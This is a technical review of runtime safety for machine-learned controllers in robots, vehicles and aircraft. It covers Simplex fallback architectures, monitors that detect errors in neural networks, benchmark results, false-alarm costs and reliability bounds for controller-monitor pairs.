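A less obvious drawback of correcting every unrecoverable command during training is that the network apparently doesn't learn which commands are unrecoverable. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the network on the replacement. In the other, the network trained on its own unrecoverable commands, with a heavy penalty, and each attempt ended at the first such command. Networks from the first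 version gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and networks from the second in none. Both training algorithms they tried gave the same result.

### Checking the fallback's plan at runtime

Unlike brakes, a fallback that has to steer several machines around one another is hard to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) therefore drops the requirement that the fallback be correct. Its decision module checks each plan the fallback produces and always keeps one safe plan stored.

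On the warehouse vehicle, the network proposes a command for the next cycle. The fallback extends it into a complete plan to carry out the command, brake fully and then stand still. The decision module simulates the plan. If the vehicle stays safe throughout the plan and indefinitely afterwards, the new plan replaces the stored one. If the plan fails this test, or the simulation takes too long, the stored plan stays. The vehicle then carries out the first command of whichever plan is now stored.

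The stored plan is safe at the start, only another safe plan can replace it, and what remains of a safe plan after its first command is still safe. This proves that the vehicle is safe in every cycle, even if both controllers produce nonsense. Engineers still have to trust the decision module, the initial plan, the measurements and the model of the machine.

This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem about performance. The network keeps control throughout if each of its commands leads to a state from which a safe plan exists, the fallback always finds such a plan, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real components only approximate these conditions. In a simulation of 12 robots crossing a circle at the same time, the decision module rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All the robots reached their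 targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, where the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

When measurements are inexact, the decision module has to check every position a robot might occupy. The range of possible positions grows as the simulation looks further ahead, because a stored list of commands doesn't react to drift. For seven robots with simple linear dynamics, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the 0.3-second cycle. Mehmood and colleagues consider such calculations intractable at present for large nonlinear machines.

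Jäger and colleagues object that checking whole plans at runtime risks missed deadlines on small computers. In the Black-Box design, a late check reduces performance but not safety, because the machine continues with its stored plan. That is acceptable for a vehicle that can stand still in an aisle for a while.

### Machines without a safe stop

A fixed-wing aircraft can't land on the spot like a drone or pull over like a car, so its fallback needs a manoeuvre that it can continue indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues start with a stored plan in which every aircraft flies clockwise circles that don't intersect. They accept a new plan only if it ends with all aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart.

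The test used simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The fallback was a set of neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system has covered encounters between two aircraft.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with runtime checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
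| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. With four aircraft, the networks were safe with or without the module, but without it they caused much wider detours. With 15, the aircraft settled into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The simulation assumes that the model of the aircraft is exact, so it leaves out wind gusts. The half-foot margin shows how closely the method follows its limit, so the 1,500 feet would have to absorb any disturbance. The simulation may also be too slow. It ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If a plan covers 30 seconds of flight (an assumed figure), checking it for 15 aircraft one after another takes about 8 seconds, but the controller chooses a new command every 2 seconds. Faster code or parallel processors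 could make the checks fast enough.

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard practice for arrangements of this kind in aircraft systems that contain complex functions. It describes a safety monitor that watches the complex function and a switch that hands control to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches a limit. An input manager checks the monitor's input data. Developers assure these surrounding parts to the level the hazard requires and do not have to assure the complex function to that level. The practice sets out an architecture, but developers still have to work out the recoverable set for each aircraft.

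A robot that balances on two wheels is harder still, because it falls over when the power goes off. Its fallback has to be another balancing controller. Let θ be the robot's lean, θ′ the rate at which the lean grows, and θ_max the largest lean from which the motors can push it upright from rest. For small angles, the robot is recoverable if

|θ + θ′/ω| < θ_max  with  ω = √(g/l)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and l the height of the robot's centre of mass above the axle. Without correction, the quantity on the left grows by a factor of e^(ωt) in a time t. For a height of 1 m, ω is 3.13 per second, so a delay of 0.2 s multiplies the quantity by 1.87. If the motors can recover from a lean of 11.5°, the monitor has to act before the lean reaches 6.1°. With a delay of 0.4 s the limit falls to 3.3°. On the warehouse vehicle, each extra tenth of a second at 2 m/s costs 20 cm of space.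 On the balancing robot, delay shrinks the recoverable set exponentially.

The fallback also has to keep working for as long as the robot stands. Protective equipment usually cuts the power when its hardware develops a fault, but the fallback can't do that safely while the robot is standing. Where the design permits, it can instead lower the robot onto a support and then switch off.

### Fewer needless interventions

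If engineers overestimate the recoverable set, the machine is unsafe, and the more they underestimate it, the more often a Simplex monitor switches to the fallback before it needs to. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives its switching rule from a barrier certificate, a function that proves the fallback stays within safe limits. In simulations of a small power grid, the rule switched to the fallback only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

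Jäger and colleagues make the estimate depend on the situation. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path, and its fallback is a conventional path-following controller. Whether the fallback can bring the robot back depends on how the path bends. A region that holds for every bend has to exclude any state that is unsafe in even one of them. The designers instead calculate a separate region R_k for each range of curvature in advance, which takes about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. While driving, the decision module combines only the regions for the set I of curvature ranges that lie ahead:

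R_now = ⋂ R_k  for k in I

Intersecting fewer regions leaves a larger safe region and causes fewer switches to the fallback. This works only if the robot has correct information about the path ahead. Jäger and colleagues estimate curvature from a series of points along the path. Using a long series smooths out noise but can underestimate how sharp a bend is.

The robot also had two fallbacks, one at 1 m/s with a wider recoverable region and one at 1.5 m/s that recovers faster. In 1,000 simulated runs of each setup, the main controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. The monitor switched at an average of 39 cm from the path with the faster fallback alone and 44 cm with both, so having both gave the main controller slightly more freedom. The robot never strayed more than 98 cm from the path. These runs compare one fallback with two and do not measure how much the situation-dependent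 region gains over a fixed one.

The idealised simulation used the same equations as the proof, and there it was enough to predict one cycle of 0.05 s ahead. On the real robot it was not. Adding up the interventions on circular tracks over all setups gives:

| Prediction ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
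| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

Even if the proof is sound, the one-step condition is only as reliable as its model, which assumes that the robot's wheels never slip and its motors respond instantly. A monitor that looks further ahead switches earlier, which compensates for the difference between the model and the real robot, but the engineers found the necessary lookahead time by trial. Seventy interventions without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 4% of interventions fail.

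In a final test, a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver steered the robot along an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the fallback took over three times, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 42 cm of the path. The decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond cycle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer in which verification supplies the monitors and safety constraints, and testing calibrates the thresholds.

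### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

A decision module also needs to know where the obstacles are. For cars, an earlier design called Perception Simplex adds a conventional lidar detector, which measures distances with laser pulses, to the learned perception system. Under stated conditions, it is certain to find any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ k·x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detection method. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, the detector finds a 40 cm obstacle at up to 30 m. A car with a delay of 0.3 s and brakes of 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 17 m/s, so its guaranteed speed is about 62 km/h. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes the car to a standstill. It doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked beside the road.

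In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) let the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away. In simulation, they ran each design 10 times with the learned system failing to detect an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The car completed its route once with Perception Simplex and seven times with the new design, without a collision. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time with the learned system alone, but stopped with either safety layer.

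Before overriding a command, the safety layer can also report the obstacle back to the planner and let it try again. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way instead of stopping in front of the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues haven't yet tested both directions of communication together, because the driving network in their main experiment can't accept a reported obstacle as a constraint.

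Their guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. They argue that relying on lane detection adds no new requirement, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous anyway. They let the safety layer use a learned function only if that function neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. This prevents either from directly affecting the other, but both can still fail from the same cause. In the experiment, one network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or heavy rain could cause errors in both at once. The safety layer might then find an obstacle that the network had missed, place it in the wrong lane and fail to brake.

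Bansal and colleagues calculate the risk when both functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same probability for the missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe action is then f₁ with Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new design. The size of the increase, which they call marginal, depends on these values. With the invented values f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the risk rises from 10% to about 51%. The effect on the road depends on how often lane errors and missed obstacles coincide, which the experiments could not measure because correct lane detection was assumed.

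## How well do monitors detect errors in learned components?

The scanner on the warehouse vehicle treats people and pallets alike. To pass pallets closely at full speed and slow down early only for people, the vehicle needs a camera and a trained person detector. If the detector mistakes a person for a pallet, the vehicle passes that person closely at full speed. To catch this error, a monitor has to judge the detector's output on every image without a correct answer to compare it with.

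### What the monitors examine

The simplest monitors check whether a system is within its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which developers designed it, such as a lit aisle and a speed below 3 m/s. They compare measured values with these limits, and engineers can verify such rules like other software. But these monitors can't detect an error that happens under permitted conditions, and the limits are hard to set. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a public set of runway images against the landing conditions they had specified for their system. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images met them.

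Other monitors compare each image with the training data. Dario and colleagues' monitor calculates an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1% of their values. A more elaborate method trains a second network to compress and reconstruct images. The network reconstructs familiar images well, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

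Activation monitors use the values that a network calculates on the way to its output. One is the box method described earlier, which draws boxes around the values from similar training images. Suppose a layer has two values, and for training images of people the first lies between 2.1 and 4.0 and the second between 0.3 and 1.2. If the network detects a person with values of 3.0 and 2.5, the monitor rejects the output because the second value is outside the box. A single odd training image can stretch a box a long way, so Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, left out the training images that the network got wrong, which were 127 of 50,000 for one network. Across their tests, the share of errors the boxes caught rose from 75% to 77%, with hardly any change in the share of alarms that were correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning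 Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which discards a prediction if the network's internal values lack the meaningful features that its output stage is known to rely on.

Confidence monitors use the output scores. A classifier usually turns its scores z into probabilities with

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 98%, and the monitor rejects an output if this figure is too low. Since networks are often confident when they are wrong, a method called ODIN raises T to as much as 1,000, which brings the probabilities close together. It also makes the threshold delicate. For a classifier with 43 kinds of traffic sign, equal probabilities would be 0.0233 each, and one benchmark set ODIN's alarm threshold at 0.0237.

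Uncertainty monitors check whether several predictions agree. The predictions can come from several networks trained on the same task, or from one network run several times with randomly chosen units switched off. A monitor would accept estimates of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 m for the distance to a person, but reject 2.8, 4.1 and 7.5 m. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin around each prediction. If the distance error stayed below 0.3 m on 990 of 1,000 labelled images, a margin of 0.3 m should contain the true distance about 99% of the time on new images of the same kind. This rate is an average over all images, so the margin may fail much more often on the hard ones.

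Finally, consistency monitors check whether outputs agree from one image to the next and between sensors. A person detected 2 m ahead in one image should not vanish in the next, and an object that the scanner measures at 4 m should not be missing from the camera's list. Checks over time are good at catching flicker, but they can't catch a detector that misses the same person in every image, because its outputs are consistent.

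### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Since a monitor could catch every error by rejecting every image, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, use three measures. Safety gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the useful work the machine loses because of the monitor:

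SG = E[S(f, m) − S(f)]

RH = E[S(f*) − S(f, m)]

AC = E[M(f) − M(f, m)]

Here f is the network, m is the monitor, and f* is a hypothetical network that never makes errors. S measures how safe the outcome of an output is, M measures the machine's progress on its task, and E is the average over the situations the machine encounters. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard of the network without a monitor.

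If every wrong output is equally dangerous and every rejected correct output equally costly, the measures reduce to counting. Suppose the person detector on the warehouse vehicle processes 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. The table shows an invented monitor at three alarm thresholds:

| Threshold | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | SG | RH | AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
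| Lenient | 15 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Medium | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.095 |
| Strict | 45 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.380 |

At the medium threshold, the monitor catches 60% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct outputs. Because correct outputs are so much more common, 95 of its 125 alarms are still false. A monitor that rejected images at random would reject wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, so a useful monitor must reject a much larger share of the wrong ones.

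Counting images can give far too good an impression. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and emergency brakes. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while a fault such as rain, sun flare or shifted pixels disturbed the camera image. The monitor checked the image contrast and the consistency of detections over time, and any alarm stopped the car. The table scores the same monitor in two ways:

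| Scored by | SG | RH | AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors in individual images and seemed to have little downside by that measure, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. A single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so alarms on about a quarter of the images were enough to keep it stopped most of the time.

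Only the accident figures correspond to monitor coverage, the share of hazardous situations that the monitor detects and averts. These figures are rough because 15% of 53 runs is about eight accidents, of which the monitor averted four. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which overstates the monitor's effectiveness. It could not drive on after a false alarm, which overstates the effect of false alarms.

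### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors has focused on detecting unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that a network works well on images like its training data and badly on others. Guérin and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating a perfect detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They could do this because they had assembled the test sets themselves and knew which images were unfamiliar. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs.

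When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, even this perfect detector typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest occurred on familiar images. It caught fewer still, and also rejected many correct outputs, when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

The network often classifies unfamiliar images correctly. In one example, a classifier was right on 93.7% of the original test images, 80.4% at double the brightness, and 55.2% at triple the brightness. There is no objective brightness at which an image becomes unfamiliar. A detector that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct outputs for every wrong one.

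The 93% also depends on the share of test images that show unknown objects. If the classifier that errs on 6.3% of familiar images is always wrong on unknown objects, the perfect detector catches 94% of all errors when half of the images show unknown objects. When only 1% do, as might be the case in a well-run warehouse, it catches 14%, because most errors then happen on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were tested on detecting the network's errors or unfamiliar images. The box method caught clearly more errors than the others, but it did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its score on unfamiliar images could therefore pick one that misses more errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, accordingly judges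 a monitor by whether it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, however familiar the images are.

### Results from benchmarks

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) is an early benchmark from LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. Its 79 test sets combined familiar images with new classes, noise, severe sensor faults, changes in weather or lighting, and manipulated images. It tested one monitor that reconstructs the input, one that uses activation boxes, and ODIN.

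Their main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where, for a monitor, TP counts justified alarms, FP false alarms, FN missed cases and TN images it rightly accepted. It is 1 if every decision is right, 0 if the decisions are no better than chance and −1 if every decision is wrong. The invented monitor at its medium threshold scores 0.33.

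On unfamiliar images, many of the scores were close to 0, and the monitors were no more accurate than a random one, according to the benchmark. A monitor that scored well in one test could score poorly in another. The reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in dense fog. On a set of everyday objects, it scored −0.01 in snow and 0.47 in fog.

Adding a monitor also made the whole system worse on familiar images:

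| System | MCC, German traffic signs | MCC, everyday objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| With input reconstruction | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| With activation boxes | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| With ODIN | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The traffic sign classifier made so few errors that the monitors' false alarms outweighed the benefit of catching them. The classifier was small, with about 100,000 parameters, and the monitors' thresholds were sometimes badly set. In one test, ODIN flagged 99% of the familiar signs as unfamiliar. Other settings or larger networks might do better. The monitors were also slow, taking about 96% of the processing time per image. Even ODIN, the fastest, needed 25 milliseconds per image on a laptop, which at 30 images a second leaves about 8 milliseconds for everything else.

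A smaller experiment by Guerin and colleagues gives an equally poor result when compared with random rejection. Their classifier was right on 79% of ordinary test images, and they added versions with altered brightness to the test set. A monitor based on the classifier's internal values had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore rejected 23% of the wrong outputs and 23% of the correct ones, as a random monitor would. A monitor with a separate reconstruction network rejected 57% of the wrong outputs, but also 45% of the correct ones.

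In their 2026 experiment, Dario and colleagues tested a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, partly because the test was strict about how closely the predicted outline had to match the runway. Three monitors worked in series. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude, another checked the four image properties described above, and the last used activation boxes. Together they cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311.

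Halving the hazard sounds like a strong result, but converting the published figures into shares makes it look weaker:

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Activation boxes | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

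The hazard fell mainly because the monitors rejected two fifths of all images. The share of wrong outputs among those they let through was almost as high as before. Only the activation boxes separated wrong outputs from correct ones to a useful degree. Dario and colleagues describe the monitors as complementary, and the shares of errors they caught support this in that the monitors mostly catch different errors. Three independent monitors with the same individual rates would together catch 51% of errors.

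The comparison is somewhat unfair to the position monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach whether or not the network's output is correct. The image-property monitor was also deliberately simple, chosen to illustrate the principle. Even so, Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

### Monitors trained to predict errors

Instead of inferring danger from unfamiliarity, developers can show a monitor examples of conditions under which the network fails. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier that reads speed limit signs and is right on 98% of clear images. They proceeded as follows:

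1. They chose two influences likely to harm the classifier, haze and blur, and wrote formulas to simulate them. For haze, each pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε its strength.
2. They applied every combination of five strengths of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, which produced 25 sets and 102,750 images.
3. They measured the classifier's accuracy on each set.
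4. They labelled each set by what the car should do. Above 70% accuracy it drives normally, between 40% and 70% it limits its speed, and below 40% it stops or hands over to a person.
5. They trained a second network to predict the label from a single image.

The monitor labeled 92% of the test images correctly. But 15 of the 25 sets carried the label for normal driving, so a program that always chose that label would be right on 60%. Vardal and colleagues describe shuffling the degraded images before splitting them into training and test data. Versions of the same original photograph almost certainly ended up in both, which may have made the test too easy.

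The label also describes a condition rather than an individual output. A set of images on which the classifier is right 75% of the time counts as normal driving, so the monitor can be correct on every image while the classifier misreads the sign in a quarter of them. On the warehouse vehicle, such a monitor could slow the vehicle when the lens is greasy, but it couldn't pick out the image in which the detector misses a person. It also learns only from the influences that its developers thought of and could simulate, so its performance under others, such as glare or darkness, is unknown.

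### Detection rates and diagnostic coverage

A monitor's detection rate in a test and diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous hardware failures that automatic checks detect, come from different kinds of evidence, so a monitor that catches 90% of errors in a test does not necessarily have 90% diagnostic coverage. The coverage of a relay test comes from a known list of failures and applies, at least roughly, to every vehicle with that relay and that test.

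For a network's errors, the detection rate is a weighted average,

detection rate = Σ w_k · c_k

where c_k is the share of errors caught under condition k, and w_k is the share of all errors that occur under that condition. In a benchmark, the person who assembles the test data sets the weights. Dario and colleagues degraded their runway images in several ways, and the shares below follow from their results:

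| Test images | Image properties: wrong / correct outputs rejected | Activation boxes: wrong / correct outputs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Medium fog | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong noise | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The monitor of image properties catches every error in a test with strong noise, but only because it rejects every image. With frosted blur, it catches about one error in six. If half of the errors came from each condition, its detection rate would be 58%. None of these figures gives the monitor's real coverage, because nobody knows in advance how often each condition will cause errors in service.

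The activation boxes do worse than chance under strong noise, rejecting 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that they are applied only to runways the network has detected, so when it detects nothing, there is no record to compare with the boxes. A person detector on the warehouse vehicle would have the same problem with missed people, its most dangerous error.

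*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers build detectors of unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone, because no representative collection of unfamiliar inputs exists. They can measure the false alarm rate and compare detectors with one another, but they cannot measure an absolute detection rate. The paper contrasts this with a simple rule whose effect can be estimated. If half of all uses outside a system's intended scope consist of driving outside Germany, and a position check catches 99% of those, the check detects at least 49.5% of out-of-scope use. The estimate depends on the assumed figure of one half, but an assessor can see how it was made and dispute it.

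Even with representative data, developers need a large sample of errors to show that a monitor has a high detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of errors, they have to test it on 299 independent errors, and it has to catch all of them. If the network errs once in a thousand images, finding that many errors means labeling about 300,000 independent images.

### What false alarms cost

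The person detector on the warehouse vehicle processes 30 images a second. If the monitor wrongly rejects one correct output in 10,000 and the vehicle brakes each time, it brakes needlessly about every five and a half minutes. To limit needless stops to one per eight-hour shift, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 860,000. The best monitor in the runway experiment wrongly rejected 8% of correct outputs. Real alarms come in clusters, for instance when the sun shines through a door, so there would be fewer separate stops than these rates suggest, but the gap between 8% and the required rate would still be a factor of many thousands.

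Each stop blocks the aisle and delays the vehicles behind. Vardal and colleagues warn that people may start to ignore a monitor with many false alarms, or switch it off. A vehicle that slowed to walking pace after an alarm instead of stopping would lose less time, and the scanner could still stop it in front of an obstacle.

Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several alarms before reacting. If false alarms occurred independently on 10% of images, three in a row would occur on 0.1%. Under the same assumption, a monitor that catches 60% of errors in single images would catch only 22%. The vehicle would also travel 20 cm further at 3 m/s before reacting. In practice, both errors and false alarms tend to persist from one image to the next, so waiting loses fewer real errors than this calculation suggests but also removes fewer false alarms.

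On some machines a false alarm is dangerous. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network looks for landing areas without roads or buildings, and a monitor re-examines each candidate at full resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. Over 420 images, the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone landed. Rejecting a good landing area sometimes left only worse ones, and in those cases the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

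## How reliable are a learned controller and its monitor together?

Suppose the network on the warehouse vehicle fails to slow down for one person in 1,000. In separate tests, the monitor fails to stop the vehicle for one person in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in a million encounters, but this is correct only if the two parts fail independently. The same situation can be hard for both, as with the object detectors compared earlier.

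### Hard situations defeat both parts

Suppose, with invented figures, that an aisle is dusty during 1% of encounters. In dust, the network and the monitor each fail 5% of the time. In clear air, each fails about once in 2,000 encounters, so the overall average is still one failure in 1,000 for each part. Even if the two fail independently within the dust, they fail together in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of dusty encounters. Overall, that makes one accident in about 40,000 encounters, 25 times as many as we would get by multiplying the two averages.

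In general,

P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities of the controller and the monitor, and θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities in a particular situation. The covariance measures how much θ_A and θ_B vary together. It may be close to zero, or even negative, if one uses a camera that works poorly in the dark and the other uses a laser that still works there.

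In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) cite experiments showing that engineers can't assume separately developed programs fail independently. They add that engineers typically don't know the covariance between the programs' failures and can't easily estimate it. Measuring it directly would require observing joint failures, which designers hope are too rare to observe.

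Researchers first studied the problem in systems that run several versions of a program side by side. In *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) show that it also affects designs in which one part does the work and another checks it. These designs are more popular and less controversial, but Popov and Strigini say the problems with them are somewhat subtler.

### Asking whether the monitor has a flaw

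Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how likely the monitor is to be imperfect, instead of how often it fails. A monitor is imperfect if it would fail dangerously on at least one demand.

The idea goes back to the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might have been able to claim that it contained no design faults.

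On the warehouse vehicle, let A be the network and B the monitor. Leaving hardware failures aside, as Littlewood and Rushby do, the argument has three steps:

1. An accident requires both parts to fail, and a perfect monitor never fails. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect monitor fails every time the network does. Then P(accident) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails | B is imperfect) · P(B is imperfect).
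3. Whether the monitor has a flaw is the same for every person the vehicle meets. If p_A is known, learning about the flaw therefore does not change the probability that the network fails this time, and the first factor is simply p_A.

With p_B now standing for the probability that the monitor is imperfect, the result is

P(accident) ≤ p_A · p_B

The third step would not work with the monitor's failures, because a monitor failure during an encounter suggests that the encounter is hard, which makes a network failure more likely.

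A finished monitor either has a flaw or doesn't, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret p_B as the share of flawed programs among all those that developers might have written for the task using the same methods.

### Adding the assessor's doubts

An assessor doesn't know p_A and p_B exactly, and beliefs about them may be linked. If the network fails in tests, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the hazard, which would also cast doubt on the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby collect such doubts in a separate number C, the probability of a fault common to both parts. They assume that a system with such a fault always fails:

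P(accident) ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessor's estimates. With Littlewood and Rushby's figures of 10⁻³ for P_A, 10⁻² for P_B and 10⁻⁵ for C, the bound is

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) · 10⁻³ · 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Other values in the same formula give:

| P_A | P_B | C | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
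| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

The product of P_A and P_B is a thousand times smaller in the third row than in the first, but the bound only halves, because C makes up nearly all of the bound in the third row. Common causes of failure limit the reliability of two-channel hardware in the same way.

The three inputs rest on different kinds of evidence. Random tests with realistic demands can support values of P_A down to about 10⁻⁴. The value of C follows British nuclear practice, where the recommended limit for claims about common cause faults is 10⁻⁵. P_B has the weakest evidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻² very conservative for a simple, formally verified monitor, but they concede that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

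If someone steps in front of the vehicle once an hour, the bound allows 2 × 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour. That rate would correspond to performance level (PL) a, although performance levels measure the rate of hardware failures, not design faults.

Combining the network with a monitor greatly reduces the testing needed. To demonstrate an accident rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 150,000 independent encounters without an accident. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻³ for the network alone takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and analysis of the monitor supports the rest of the claim. But if the monitor fails even once in its final tests, engineers can no longer claim that it is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace it.

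They also describe an alternative that doesn't use C, summed up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. That leaves a 15% doubt, and if the claim is false, the calculation doesn't limit how often the system might fail.

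### Continuous control and needless interventions

The network on the warehouse vehicle drives all the time, so a rate per hour suits it better than a probability per demand. For a controller with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby derive

accident rate ≤ M₁ + F_A · P_B1

F_A is the rate of dangerous errors by the controller, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor can miss one. M₁ is the rate of accidents from mechanisms that both parts share, such as a common sensor. In an invented example, if the controller makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours, P_B1 is 10⁻³ and M₁ is 10⁻⁶ an hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. Without the monitor, the rate would be 10⁻² an hour.

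Needless interventions have a bound of the same form:

needless interventions ≤ M₂ + F_N · P_B2

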